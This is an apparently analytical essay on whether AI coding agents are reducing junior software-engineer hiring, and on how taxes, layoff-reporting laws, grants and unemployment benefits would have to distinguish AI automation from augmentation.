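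Anthropic's interests are a further reason for caution, because a report that Claude does junior engineers' work is good publicity with companies that employ engineers. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026) summarises a Guardian article in which outside researchers questioned Anthropic's motives and the report's framing, at a time when the company was expected to list its shares. The hiring figures are still hard to dismiss, because Anthropic knows whom it hired. The claim that AI caused the change rests more on explanations from Anthropic's managers. These agree with the company's interviews with 58 customers, two-thirds of which said AI had led them to hire less, according to Neely.

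### Both effects in the same job postings

The Burning Glass Institute's *Beyond the Binary* uses millions of job postings to track other employers' demand for individual skills. It compares skills that AI was likely to automate or augment with a baseline group. Demand was 16% more likely to fall for skills exposed to automation than for baseline skills, and 7% more likely to rise for skills exposed to augmentation. These differences are modest. If demand fell for 50 of every 100 baseline skills, it would have fallen for 58 of every 100 skills exposed to automation.

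The institute also found that the jobs with the most automation were those with the most augmentation, which makes occupations hard to sort into one category or the other. Its example is the project manager, whose job survives while the daily work changes. A software engineer's job would fit as well, since an employer might drop routine coding from an advertisement and add experience in system design. On this evidence, the distinction works for skills but not for whole jobs.

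The payroll result is also harder to interpret because automating and complementary uses of AI tend to occur in the same occupations, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues could separate them only by statistical means. Job postings record what employers ask for, not whom they hire, and firms sometimes advertise jobs they do not fill. The institute also published its findings less than three years after ChatGPT's launch, when coding agents had only recently reached a mass market.

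### Interest rates, over-hiring, tax and offshoring

Fortune (2026) reports that critics challenged the payroll study as soon as its first version appeared. The simplest objection is that other events also affected technology companies in 2022. The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates that March, eight months before ChatGPT's launch, and expensive borrowing hurts companies that spend now in the hope of later profits. Many software companies had also hired heavily during the pandemic.

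Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several rival explanations by adding controls to their comparison of the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, this time among firms that they could follow back to 2018:

| What the comparison controls for | Employment gap, ages 22–25 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 points |
| Working from home | 15.2 points |
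| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 points |
| All three | 8.0 points |

Controlling for interest rates barely changes the gap, but controlling for education halves it. With all three controls, the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a gap of zero. Employers may have wanted fewer graduates of every kind for reasons unrelated to AI, and exposed occupations may have suffered because they employ many graduates. Or AI may be best at what graduates learn at university, in which case controlling for education removes part of the effect the economists were trying to measure. The study does not show which explanation is right.

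A general slowdown in hiring is a subtler alternative explanation. American employers have recently hired and dismissed fewer people in all kinds of jobs. People whose jobs require a degree enter the labour market at 22 or later, so a hiring freeze affects them when they are in the study's youngest age group. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap in jobs that do not require a degree and among 18- to 21-year-olds, which is evidence against this explanation.

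They also argue that the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, which would not be expected if borrowing costs were the cause. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because a single hiring cut can reduce the number of young engineers for years. In the example of the company that cut its junior hiring from 25 to 20 a year, the number kept falling for four years. A cut that began in late 2022 and never reversed would still have been reducing the number of 22- to 25-year-olds in June 2026. Their argument against over-hiring as the cause is better, because exposed occupations had already returned to about their pre-pandemic position relative to others by November 2022, and the later fall took them below it.

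A tax change also made software engineers more expensive to employ. From 2022, US tax law required firms to deduct the cost of developing software over five years, or fifteen if the work took place abroad, instead of all at once. In the first year a firm could deduct only a tenth of the cost of domestic work. A start-up that took in $1 million and spent all of it on American engineers would have had a taxable profit of $900,000 and a tax bill of $189,000, with no money left to pay it. Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic work in July 2025. The rule applied to engineers of every age, so it does not explain why the young fared worse, except that firms under pressure may find it easiest to stop recruiting, which would affect young engineers most.

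Offshoring would explain the age pattern. The work that an engineer can give to an agent in one request is often work that a company can send to a contractor in another country, and juniors do most of it. So the automation score might reflect which jobs were easy to send abroad. The payroll findings broadly hold up in checks for remote work and outsourcing, and many of the firms that Anthropic interviewed had reduced their use of offshore contractors. Still, the effects of offshoring are difficult to separate from those of AI because both would lead to job losses for the same people.

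Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that the gap remains when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations. This is evidence against the view that the whole pattern comes from the technology industry, but it doesn't help much with software engineers, because the analysis excludes them. AI could have reduced junior hiring in customer service while higher interest rates and the tax rule caused most of the decline in software. The best evidence about engineers is Raymond and Dillon's study of firms that adopted Copilot early, which found a sharp drop in technical hiring but does not report the drop by age.

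### Evidence from other countries

France, Canada and Denmark had different tax rules and pandemic booms from the United States, so they offer a partial check on whether those factors explain the American pattern. *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (Banque de France, October 2026) reports a similar pattern in France, where permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in AI-exposed occupations than in others since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount.

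Statistics Canada, by contrast, found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026). Hiring of young Canadians also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which is consistent with employers becoming cautious about recruiting in general.

The Decoder reports that a study of 25,000 workers in Denmark found no measurable change in wages or hours despite heavy use of AI. But wages and hours cover only people who have jobs, and the American and French losses are among people who were not hired. SIEPR mentions other research that found hiring of young workers exposed to AI fell in the United States and Britain from 2022. That is early for AI to be the main cause, since ChatGPT was released only at the end of November that year.

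AI has also had little visible effect on the American economy as a whole. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Anthropic's economist, Peter McCrory, saw no significant impact on the labour market, with unemployment at 4.2% in June. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the payroll sample, so even a large fall in their hiring would barely show in the national figures.

The evidence that junior hiring has fallen is stronger than the evidence that AI caused the fall. The American payroll records, the French figures and Anthropic's own hiring all show juniors losing out. How much of this is due to AI is uncertain, and more so for software engineers than for AI-exposed workers in general, because so much else happened to their industry at the same time.

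### Who will train the next seniors?

Employers who gain from having fewer juniors now will still need experienced engineers later, unless agents learn to do that work too. Hochstein worries that an industry that stops hiring juniors will eventually run out of seniors.

Juniors learn partly by doing the work that agents now take over. Neely discusses the company that no longer needed junior analysts because its executives could query databases with AI, and argues that juniors learn to spot doubtful results by writing such queries themselves and justifying them to others. The junior engineer in the export-button example would have learned how the billing system works by writing the code, getting it wrong and hearing from the senior engineer why one customer could see another's invoices.

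Juniors who still have jobs may also learn less from colleagues. According to Interview Query's *Inside Anthropic*, an engineer in an earlier Anthropic staff study said that junior people came with questions less often because they asked Claude first. An agent may give a better answer than a busy colleague, but then the senior engineer doesn't find out what the junior has misunderstood, and the junior misses whatever else the senior would have mentioned.

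No single firm has much reason to solve this. In the earlier cost comparison, the firm with the billing page paid $160 when the senior engineer did everything and $200 when a junior engineer took part. The extra $40 went partly toward training the junior, who may become a good engineer and then leave for another employer. Anthropic can hire experienced people whom other companies trained. If most software companies tried to do the same, they would be competing for experienced engineers while none of them trained new ones.

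Wilmers and colleagues acknowledge that none of Anthropic's measures for its staff, such as share ownership and moves to new roles, directly addresses the slowdown in junior hiring. These measures only help people the company has already hired.

The shortage would take years to appear. If an engineer needs about eight years to become senior, the graduates whom firms did not hire in 2026 will be missing from the senior ranks in 2034. Unless agents can design and review software unaided by then, the remaining senior engineers will be scarce and expensive, and some of the rise in their pay will come from the lack of younger rivals rather than from AI making their skills more valuable. Payroll data would show that rise as a gain for experienced workers in an AI-exposed occupation, and economists now count similar gains as evidence that AI complements such workers.

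## Policies that would have to tell automation from augmentation

Economists disagree about why junior engineers are finding fewer jobs, but three American states have already passed or changed laws on AI and layoffs, and members of Congress have proposed several more. Some of these measures, such as a tax on automation, a grant for AI that helps workers and a duty to report jobs lost to AI, require an official or employer to judge whether AI is replacing workers or helping them. Longer unemployment benefits do not, because people who lose their jobs receive the money whatever the cause.

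### Nine proposals for pro-worker AI

Acemoglu and colleagues end their paper with nine proposals for steering AI towards pro-worker uses. The proposals differ in whether anyone would have to recognise a pro-worker tool:

| Proposal | What someone would have to judge | Needs the label? |
|---|---|---|
| Public spending on AI in health care and education | Which tools support nurses and teachers instead of replacing them | Yes |
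| Research grants | Which projects are likely to lead to pro-worker AI | Yes |
| Prizes for competing developers | Which entry does most for workers | Yes |
| AI experts in government | Nothing directly, but the experts would advise on the choices above | Indirectly |
| Equal taxes on labour and on equipment and software | What counts as labour and what as software | No |
| Antitrust enforcement | Whether a dominant firm is shutting out rivals | No |
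| A say for workers in how employers use AI | Which uses workers and employers can accept | No |
| Protection against "expertise theft" | Whose work trained a model | No |
| Looser occupational licensing | Who is competent to do a task | No |

Public spending gives governments the most leverage. In 2023, government insurance paid 43% of America's $4.9 trillion health care bill, and public money covers an estimated 92% of spending on schools. Acemoglu and colleagues point to a 2009 law that used payments and penalties to spread electronic health records from about 10% of hospitals to nearly all in less than a decade. Officials could easily check whether a hospital had electronic records, but it is much harder to check, when a hospital buys a tool for its nurses, whether the tool will make their skills more valuable.

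Most software engineers work outside the sectors that these purchases would influence, so the other proposals matter more to them. Looser licensing would change little, because American software engineers generally don't need a licence, and the billing analyst may already build whatever her employer lets her build. Protection against expertise theft could matter a great deal. Acemoglu and colleagues use the term partly for firms that train AI on their own employees' work, which they compare to asking someone to train an apprentice designed to replace them. Ten years of a senior engineer's review comments would be excellent training material for an agent that reviews billing code. A law that gave engineers some control over that material would apply whether the firm meant the agent to help them or replace them.

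### What an automation tax would tax

In October 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders's minority staff on the Senate's Health, Education, Labor and Pensions (HELP) Committee proposed a robot tax in *The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers*. It would be "a direct excise tax on these technologies", with the revenue going to workers harmed by AI. An excise tax falls on a particular good, such as petrol or tobacco, so a law would have to specify the good, and it is far from obvious what that would be for the firm that wants an export button.

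Suppose the tax falls on jobs that AI eliminates. The firm dismisses nobody, but it decides not to advertise for another junior engineer, and the billing analyst builds the button with the coding agent. To collect the tax, an inspector would have to show that the firm would have hired the engineer without the agent. The firm could reply that it would have gone without the button instead, and that might well be true.

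A tax on the agent itself is easy to collect. At a rate of 10% on a subscription of $1,000 a month, the firm pays $100 whether the analyst uses the agent to build a button, the junior engineer uses it to learn how the billing system stores refunds, or the senior engineer uses it to trace a difficult fault. Because this taxes AI software in general, it also makes the helpful uses more expensive. Lawmakers would still have to define which software the tax covers. Compilers took over nearly all the work of writing machine code, but few people would want to tax them. If the law taxed only "agents", suppliers could sell the same product as an "assistant".

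A narrower tax could apply only to AI work that no person checks. In the earlier example of chained steps, the agent writes the code and then the tests, and the engineer spends 11.7 minutes on a single check at the end, so the code would be taxable. If the engineer checks the code and writes the tests by hand, the two steps take 19.1 minutes and nothing is taxable. At $60 an hour, the extra 7.4 minutes cost the firm $7.40, so it would switch whenever the tax exceeded that. The tax would then create a little more human work, which may be what its supporters want. But the firm could also have the engineer click "approve" without reading anything, which takes a few seconds and looks the same as a real check in a log.

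The HELP staff's forecast shows how labels of this kind can mislead. The staff asked an AI model, GPT-4.1, to rate how far AI and other machines could automate each task in 774 occupations within ten years. They combined the ratings into a score for each occupation and treated the score as the percentage of its workers who would lose their jobs. This produced an estimate of 97 million lost jobs, including 54% of software developers' jobs. The staff admit that nobody knows what will happen. But even if the ratings were perfect, treating the scores as job losses would be unsound, because the share of tasks that AI takes over is not the same as the share of workers who lose their jobs. A tax based on such scores would have the same flaw.

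### What employers have to report

Reporting duties are further along than automation taxes. New York already has a checkbox for automation on its mass-layoff notices, but almost every employer leaves it blank. An employment lawyer quoted in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) said that until the state gives clear guidance, "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox". The article contrasts the lack of New York notices citing AI with figures from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks announced job cuts. Employers across the country cited AI for 142,393 cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, or 21% of the total, up from 54,694 in the same period of 2025. The two counts cover different places and periods, but the contrast suggests that employers give different reasons to different audiences.

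A California law enacted in September goes further, though it does not take effect until July 2027. According to CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026), it applies when AI or other automated technology causes a mass layoff "in whole or in substantial part". The employer must then list the job functions that the technology will automate, and the state will publish quarterly totals. A Connecticut law in force since October 2026 requires employers that file layoff notices to say whether the cuts are connected to AI or other technological change.

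Earlier versions of the California bill would also have required employers to notify the state of a "technological cessation in hiring", which an analysis for the California Legislature defined as a permanent end to hiring for an occupation or position, caused entirely by AI or other automation. This duty was still in the bill on 20 August, according to RCRC's *Bill of the Week* (2026), but legislators removed it before the final vote. Instead, the state's employment department must report on AI's effects on hiring by January 2028. The removal of the duty is a serious omission, because most of the evidence on young engineers concerns people whom firms did not hire. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, policymakers lacked reliable data on hiring freezes as well as layoffs.

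In Congress, the U.S. Senate's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025), which the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Mark Warner introduced in November 2025, would cover more than layoffs. Within 30 days of the end of each quarter, listed companies and federal agencies would have to report:

- people they laid off, if this was "substantially due" to AI replacing or automating what those people did;
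- people they hired because of AI;
- posts that someone had held in the previous quarter and that they decided not to fill because of AI;
- people they were retraining because of AI.

The Labor Department would publish the figures and decide which private companies to include. The bill has yet to leave committee, according to *S. 3108 (119th) Passage Likelihood* by PolicySoup, a website that tracks legislation. The companion bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2026), dates from June. Both bills will lapse unless they pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

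### The export button on an official form

The firm that wants the button dismisses nobody, leaves one junior unhired and gives the work to the billing analyst. The reporting rules would capture very little of this:

| Rule | What triggers a report | What the firm would report |
|---|---|---|
| New York and Connecticut, in force | A mass layoff | Nothing |
| California, from July 2027 | A mass layoff, relocation or termination | Nothing |
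| Hiring notice that California dropped | A permanent end to hiring for an occupation or position | Nothing, if it might hire a junior next year |
| Senate bill, in committee | The end of each quarter, if the law covers the firm | Possibly one person retrained |

The Senate bill would miss the junior engineer because nobody had ever held the post. Even for an existing post, whether a firm must report it depends on when the firm decides not to fill it. Suppose a junior engineer resigns in February. If the firm decides in May not to replace her, it must report the post for the second quarter, because she held it during the first. If it decides in July, it reports nothing, because nobody held the post in the second quarter. A firm that leaves the vacancy open indefinitely without deciding also has nothing to report.

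The analyst, however, might appear in the figures. If the firm pays for a course on working with the agent, it can count her as retrained because of AI. If it also hires an experienced engineer to supervise its agents, that counts as a job created by AI. The official record would then show one hire, one worker retrained and no jobs lost, even though the firm had stopped recruiting graduates.

Most layoffs have several causes, and a company that over-hired, lost a customer and bought a coding agent in the same year can honestly cite any of them. An earlier version of California's bill covered only job losses that AI caused entirely, which would have exempted almost every employer. The final version requires only that AI be a "substantial part" of the cause. This looser test captures more cases but also lets companies present ordinary cost-cutting as modernisation. Narayanan and Kapoor's examples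 suggest that some already do this when they speak to investors.

Witnesses suggested ways around the problem at a July 2026 Senate hearing on the AI Workforce PREPARE Act. The bill, from Republican Jim Banks and Democrat John Hickenlooper, would add questions about AI to federal surveys and require employers to disclose whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff. Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026) reports that Carol Rogers of the Indiana Business Research Center asked for standard definitions so that researchers could make valid comparisons. Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center, a think tank at George Mason University, wanted employers to add each worker's occupation to the wage records they already file.

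Palagashvili's idea suits software engineering better because it doesn't ask employers to report causes. Employers know whom they employ and what they pay them, and they have little reason to misstate either. Economists can look for causes afterwards, as Brynjolfsson and his Stanford colleagues did with ADP's payroll records. Wage records that listed occupations would show a fall in the number of junior engineers even if every employer denied that AI played a part. They still would not record the analyst's new work, since her job title might never change.

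### Capabilities that are both widespread and scarce

For grants and prizes, the first difficulty is defining what counts as pro-worker AI. Gans, whose model of automated tasks supports part of the case for AI as a complement to workers, was "very much annoyed" by the paper on pro-worker AI. He objects that it requires a technology both to expand what workers can do and to make their expertise more valuable, and that these requirements tend to conflict. Expertise earns a premium because few people have it, as Autor himself has argued. A technology that gives a capability to many more people will usually lower the price of that capability.

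Gans draws a comparison with education. When few people could read and write, those who could did very well out of it, and universal schooling ended their advantage. He doesn't recall anyone calling schooling bad for workers. The five-way scheme, though, would class teaching people to read as expertise-levelling, with mixed effects, alongside the pulse oximeter. Gans thinks most people would consider expertise-levelling tools pro-worker, and many who watched a billing analyst build her first program would agree.

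The definition is less contradictory than Gans suggests, because the value of a skill also depends on demand. If an agent lets 20 people at a firm build billing features where only 10 could before, each person's skill can still gain value, provided the firm comes to want more than twice as many features. New tasks, such as the spacecraft repairs in the aircraft example, avoid the conflict because they bring no newcomers into anyone's existing job. Acemoglu and colleagues call their definition demanding and say that technologies that don't meet it may still be good for society.

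But if a tool can fail the definition and still be good for most people, a government needs a further reason to favour tools that pass. A grant committee that followed the definition strictly would choose a tool for spacecraft technicians over one that let a million office workers write their own software, though many voters would prefer the second.

### What the market gets wrong

Gans would instead start by asking what the price of AI leaves out, just as economists decided that fossil fuels were a problem because the price of coal left out the cost of pollution. He considers the nine proposals a "laundry list" of things their authors would like anyway. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank that favours free markets, took up his critique a few days after the paper appeared. *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (AEI, 2026) also argues that officials lack the detailed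 knowledge to pick winning technologies, and prefers training, competition and stronger safety nets.

The paper on pro-worker AI briefly discusses market failures, as Gans acknowledges. Managers may automate to weaken a hostile union. The leading AI companies already sell automation to businesses, so new products tend to automate work too. Start-ups build what those companies or their customers will buy. Researchers pursue machines that can do everything people do partly because their field admires that goal.

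The clearest failure concerns workers who earn more than they could elsewhere. In an invented example, an engineer produces $200,000 worth of software a year and earns $150,000, but would earn $110,000 in another job. The firm makes $50,000. An agent that produced $180,000 worth of software for $125,000 would leave the firm with $55,000.

| | Engineer | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the software | $200,000 | $180,000 |
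| What the firm pays | $150,000 | $125,000 |
| Firm's profit | $50,000 | $55,000 |
| Engineer's gain over the next best job | $40,000 | $0 |
| Total gain | $90,000 | $55,000 |

The firm chooses the agent and gains $5,000, while the engineer loses $40,000. Together they are $35,000 worse off, and the firm's software is worth less. In this case the market price does leave something out, because the firm counts the engineer's extra pay as a cost when it is a transfer from the firm to the engineer. Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence by Acemoglu and Restrepo that firms direct automation towards such highly paid work. Well-paid software engineers do work of this kind, but nobody has measured how much of the spending on coding agents is meant to save on their extra pay.

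The example also answers part of Gans's complaint about the link between causes and remedies. Any tax change that made the engineer more than $5,000 cheaper relative to the agent would reverse the firm's decision. Antitrust enforcement addresses the dominance of a few AI companies in a similarly direct way. The link is much looser for grants and prizes. They might offset the fashion for automation among researchers, but no one knows how strong that fashion is or how large the grants would have to be.

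### The patent examiners' search tool

Tadepalli accepts that some policies should change the incentives to automate, but he objects to policies that try to change the technology through purchasing, grants and prizes. He argues that nobody can certify in advance that a tool is good for workers, because its effect depends on how the rest of the economy responds. He tests this argument on one of the paper's own examples, an AI search tool at the US Patent and Trademark Office.

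Before granting a patent, an examiner must search earlier patents and publications to check that the invention is new. Examiners used to search by exact conditions, such as an author's name or a year, and might spend a full day sifting through thousands of documents for one application. In 2021 the patent office began to add AI to its search software. A feature called More Like This, which the contractor Accenture Federal Services developed with the office, takes a document the examiner has found relevant and suggests others with similar ideas, even if they use different words. Examiners now get answers in seconds that used to take hours. By June 2024, almost 80% of examiners had used at least one of the AI search features.

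Acemoglu and colleagues give only a "tentative" yes on whether the tool is pro-worker, because the office could use the time saved either to make more thorough judgements or to employ fewer examiners. Tadepalli concludes that a grant or prize committee could not have known whether to reward the tool, since the same software could lead to either result.

He is right about a committee that has to decide before anyone uses the tool. But the patent office is in a better position, because it buys the software and also decides how many examiners to employ and how long they get for each application. It could promise to keep the examiners and use the time saved for deeper searches. The label would then describe the office's staffing policy, which an auditor or a union could check a year later. A school district that bought a tool for teachers could make the same promise, but a developer that won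 a grant for a coding agent could not, because it wouldn't control its customers' hiring.

Grants can also support goals that are easier to test. Acemoglu and colleagues would fund research on how to design AI so that people using it make better decisions and keep learning. Studies have found that some combinations of a person and an AI outperform either alone, while others do worse. An experiment can settle this for a particular tool, and could show, for example, whether a junior engineer who works with an agent for six months can still find a fault without it. A tool that passed might still lead a firm to hire fewer juniors, but those it did hire would learn more.

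### How good a label has to be

Governments often rely on imprecise categories. American tax law taxes wages and capital gains at different rates, although accountants find ways to turn one into the other. The legal definition of a mass layoff excludes small ones. An imperfect label can still be useful if mistakes do little harm and cheating is difficult, so the distinction between automation and augmentation may be good enough for one policy and useless for another.

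Classification errors matter least for research grants. If a fifth of the projects turn out to help employers replace workers, the government has wasted some money and perhaps learned something. Errors matter more for reporting requirements, because employers classify their own cases, and a false count of zero in New York can mislead legislators into thinking that no automation is happening. Errors would matter most for a tax on automation, because each classification would affect what a firm owes, and software firms could change the classification by adding a human check, renaming a product or waiting until July to cancel a vacancy.

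People inside a workplace can tell automation from augmentation more accurately than officials can. Workers who test video games at ZeniMax, a Microsoft subsidiary, won a union agreement in 2023 that commits the company to uses of AI that "augment human ingenuity and capacities", according to the Senate HELP Committee minority staff. A tax inspector would struggle to apply that phrase, but a tester who sees an AI take over fault reports knows what the work involved before, and the union can raise the change with the company. The effect of such a clause depends on the union's strength, and only 9% of American workers belonged to a union in 2024.

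### Policies that need no label

Taxing wages and software at the same rate can change a firm's choice between them without anyone classifying its tools as automating or augmenting. Suppose a piece of code would cost a firm $100 in a junior engineer's wages or $104 in agent fees. With a 10% tax on wages and none on software, the engineer costs $110, so the firm uses the agent. With a 5% tax on both, the engineer costs $105 and the agent $109.20, so the firm uses the engineer. The same 5% applies if a senior engineer uses the agent as a helper. The HELP staff want to end early write-offs for equipment and software, which they say account for about half of the tax code's bias towards automation. They estimate that this would raise about $1.5 trillion over ten years. In 2025, Congress expanded these write-offs by about $360 billion.

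Equal taxes could help software engineers only to a limited extent. If the agent costs $20 instead of $104, it is cheaper than the junior engineer at any tax rate that applies to both. The line between labour and software is also blurred in this industry, because engineers' wages are a large part of the cost of making software. The tax rule that Congress reversed in 2025 treated those wages as an investment, so a law meant to favour labour over software would have to specify whether an engineer's salary counted as labour or software.

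California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has made the same complaint, that the payroll tax system "taxes jobs and then subsidizes automation". AFP's *California governor orders a plan to cope with AI job upheaval* (2026) reports that his 21 May executive order told state agencies to work with universities and industry on severance standards, employment insurance, training and better tracking of hiring and layoffs. The order started work on a plan but did not change taxes or benefits. The layoff-notice law is the most concrete measure the state has passed since.

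Unemployment insurance also doesn't have to tell automation from augmentation. *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026) describes a bill that Senator Ron Wyden and other Democrats introduced in October 2026. It would set minimum standards for state benefits, cover more kinds of workers and extend benefits from the usual maximum of 26 weeks to as many as 52 when unemployment reaches 8.5%. Nobody would have to prove that AI was responsible. But unemployment was 4.2% in June 2026, so the rate would have to double before the longest benefits began, and job losses among young engineers alone would hardly raise it. Unemployment benefits also do little for graduates who never got a job, unless lawmakers extend them to first-time jobseekers. Wage insurance, which pays part of the difference when someone has to take a lower-paid job, does little for these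 graduates too.

Other proposals would share the gains from AI through employers. The HELP staff want large companies to give workers at least 20% of their stock and 45% of their board seats, and to adopt a 32-hour week with no loss of pay. For someone who now works 40 hours, that week raises hourly pay by 25%, so output per hour would also have to rise by 25% to keep the firm's labor cost per unit of output the same. Most workplace experiments with AI have found gains of 15 to 30%. The shorter week would also make an hour of an engineer's time more expensive relative to an hour of an agent's, which would strengthen the incentive to automate. Stock and board seats would go to the senior engineer and the analyst, who have jobs at the firm, but not to the junior it never hired.

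A tax on the companies that profit from AI avoids some of these gaps. Senator Mark Kelly's *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026) announced a bill under which the companies that benefit most from AI would pay into a federal trust fund for workers, jobseekers and communities. Drafters have to decide which companies benefit most, and a supplier with few rivals could pass the cost on to its customers. But they don't have to decide whether the billing analyst's request to the agent was automation, because the supplier would owe the same tax either way. In Senator Mark Kelly's *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026), supporters describe the fund partly as help for people displaced by technology. If the fund's managers had to check that each applicant had lost a job to AI, they would have to identify automation before paying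 out money. If any jobseeker could apply for training or paid work, the junior engineer could apply without that check.

Tadepalli regards taxes, antitrust enforcement and the other incentive policies as redistribution, and calls it a rhetorical trick to present them as a better kind of AI. Redistribution is a fair description of a trust fund or a longer unemployment benefit. Equal taxes, however, would change which tools firms buy and, over time, which tools developers think are worth building. They could shift some development towards AI that works with engineers, without officials having to identify which products do so.
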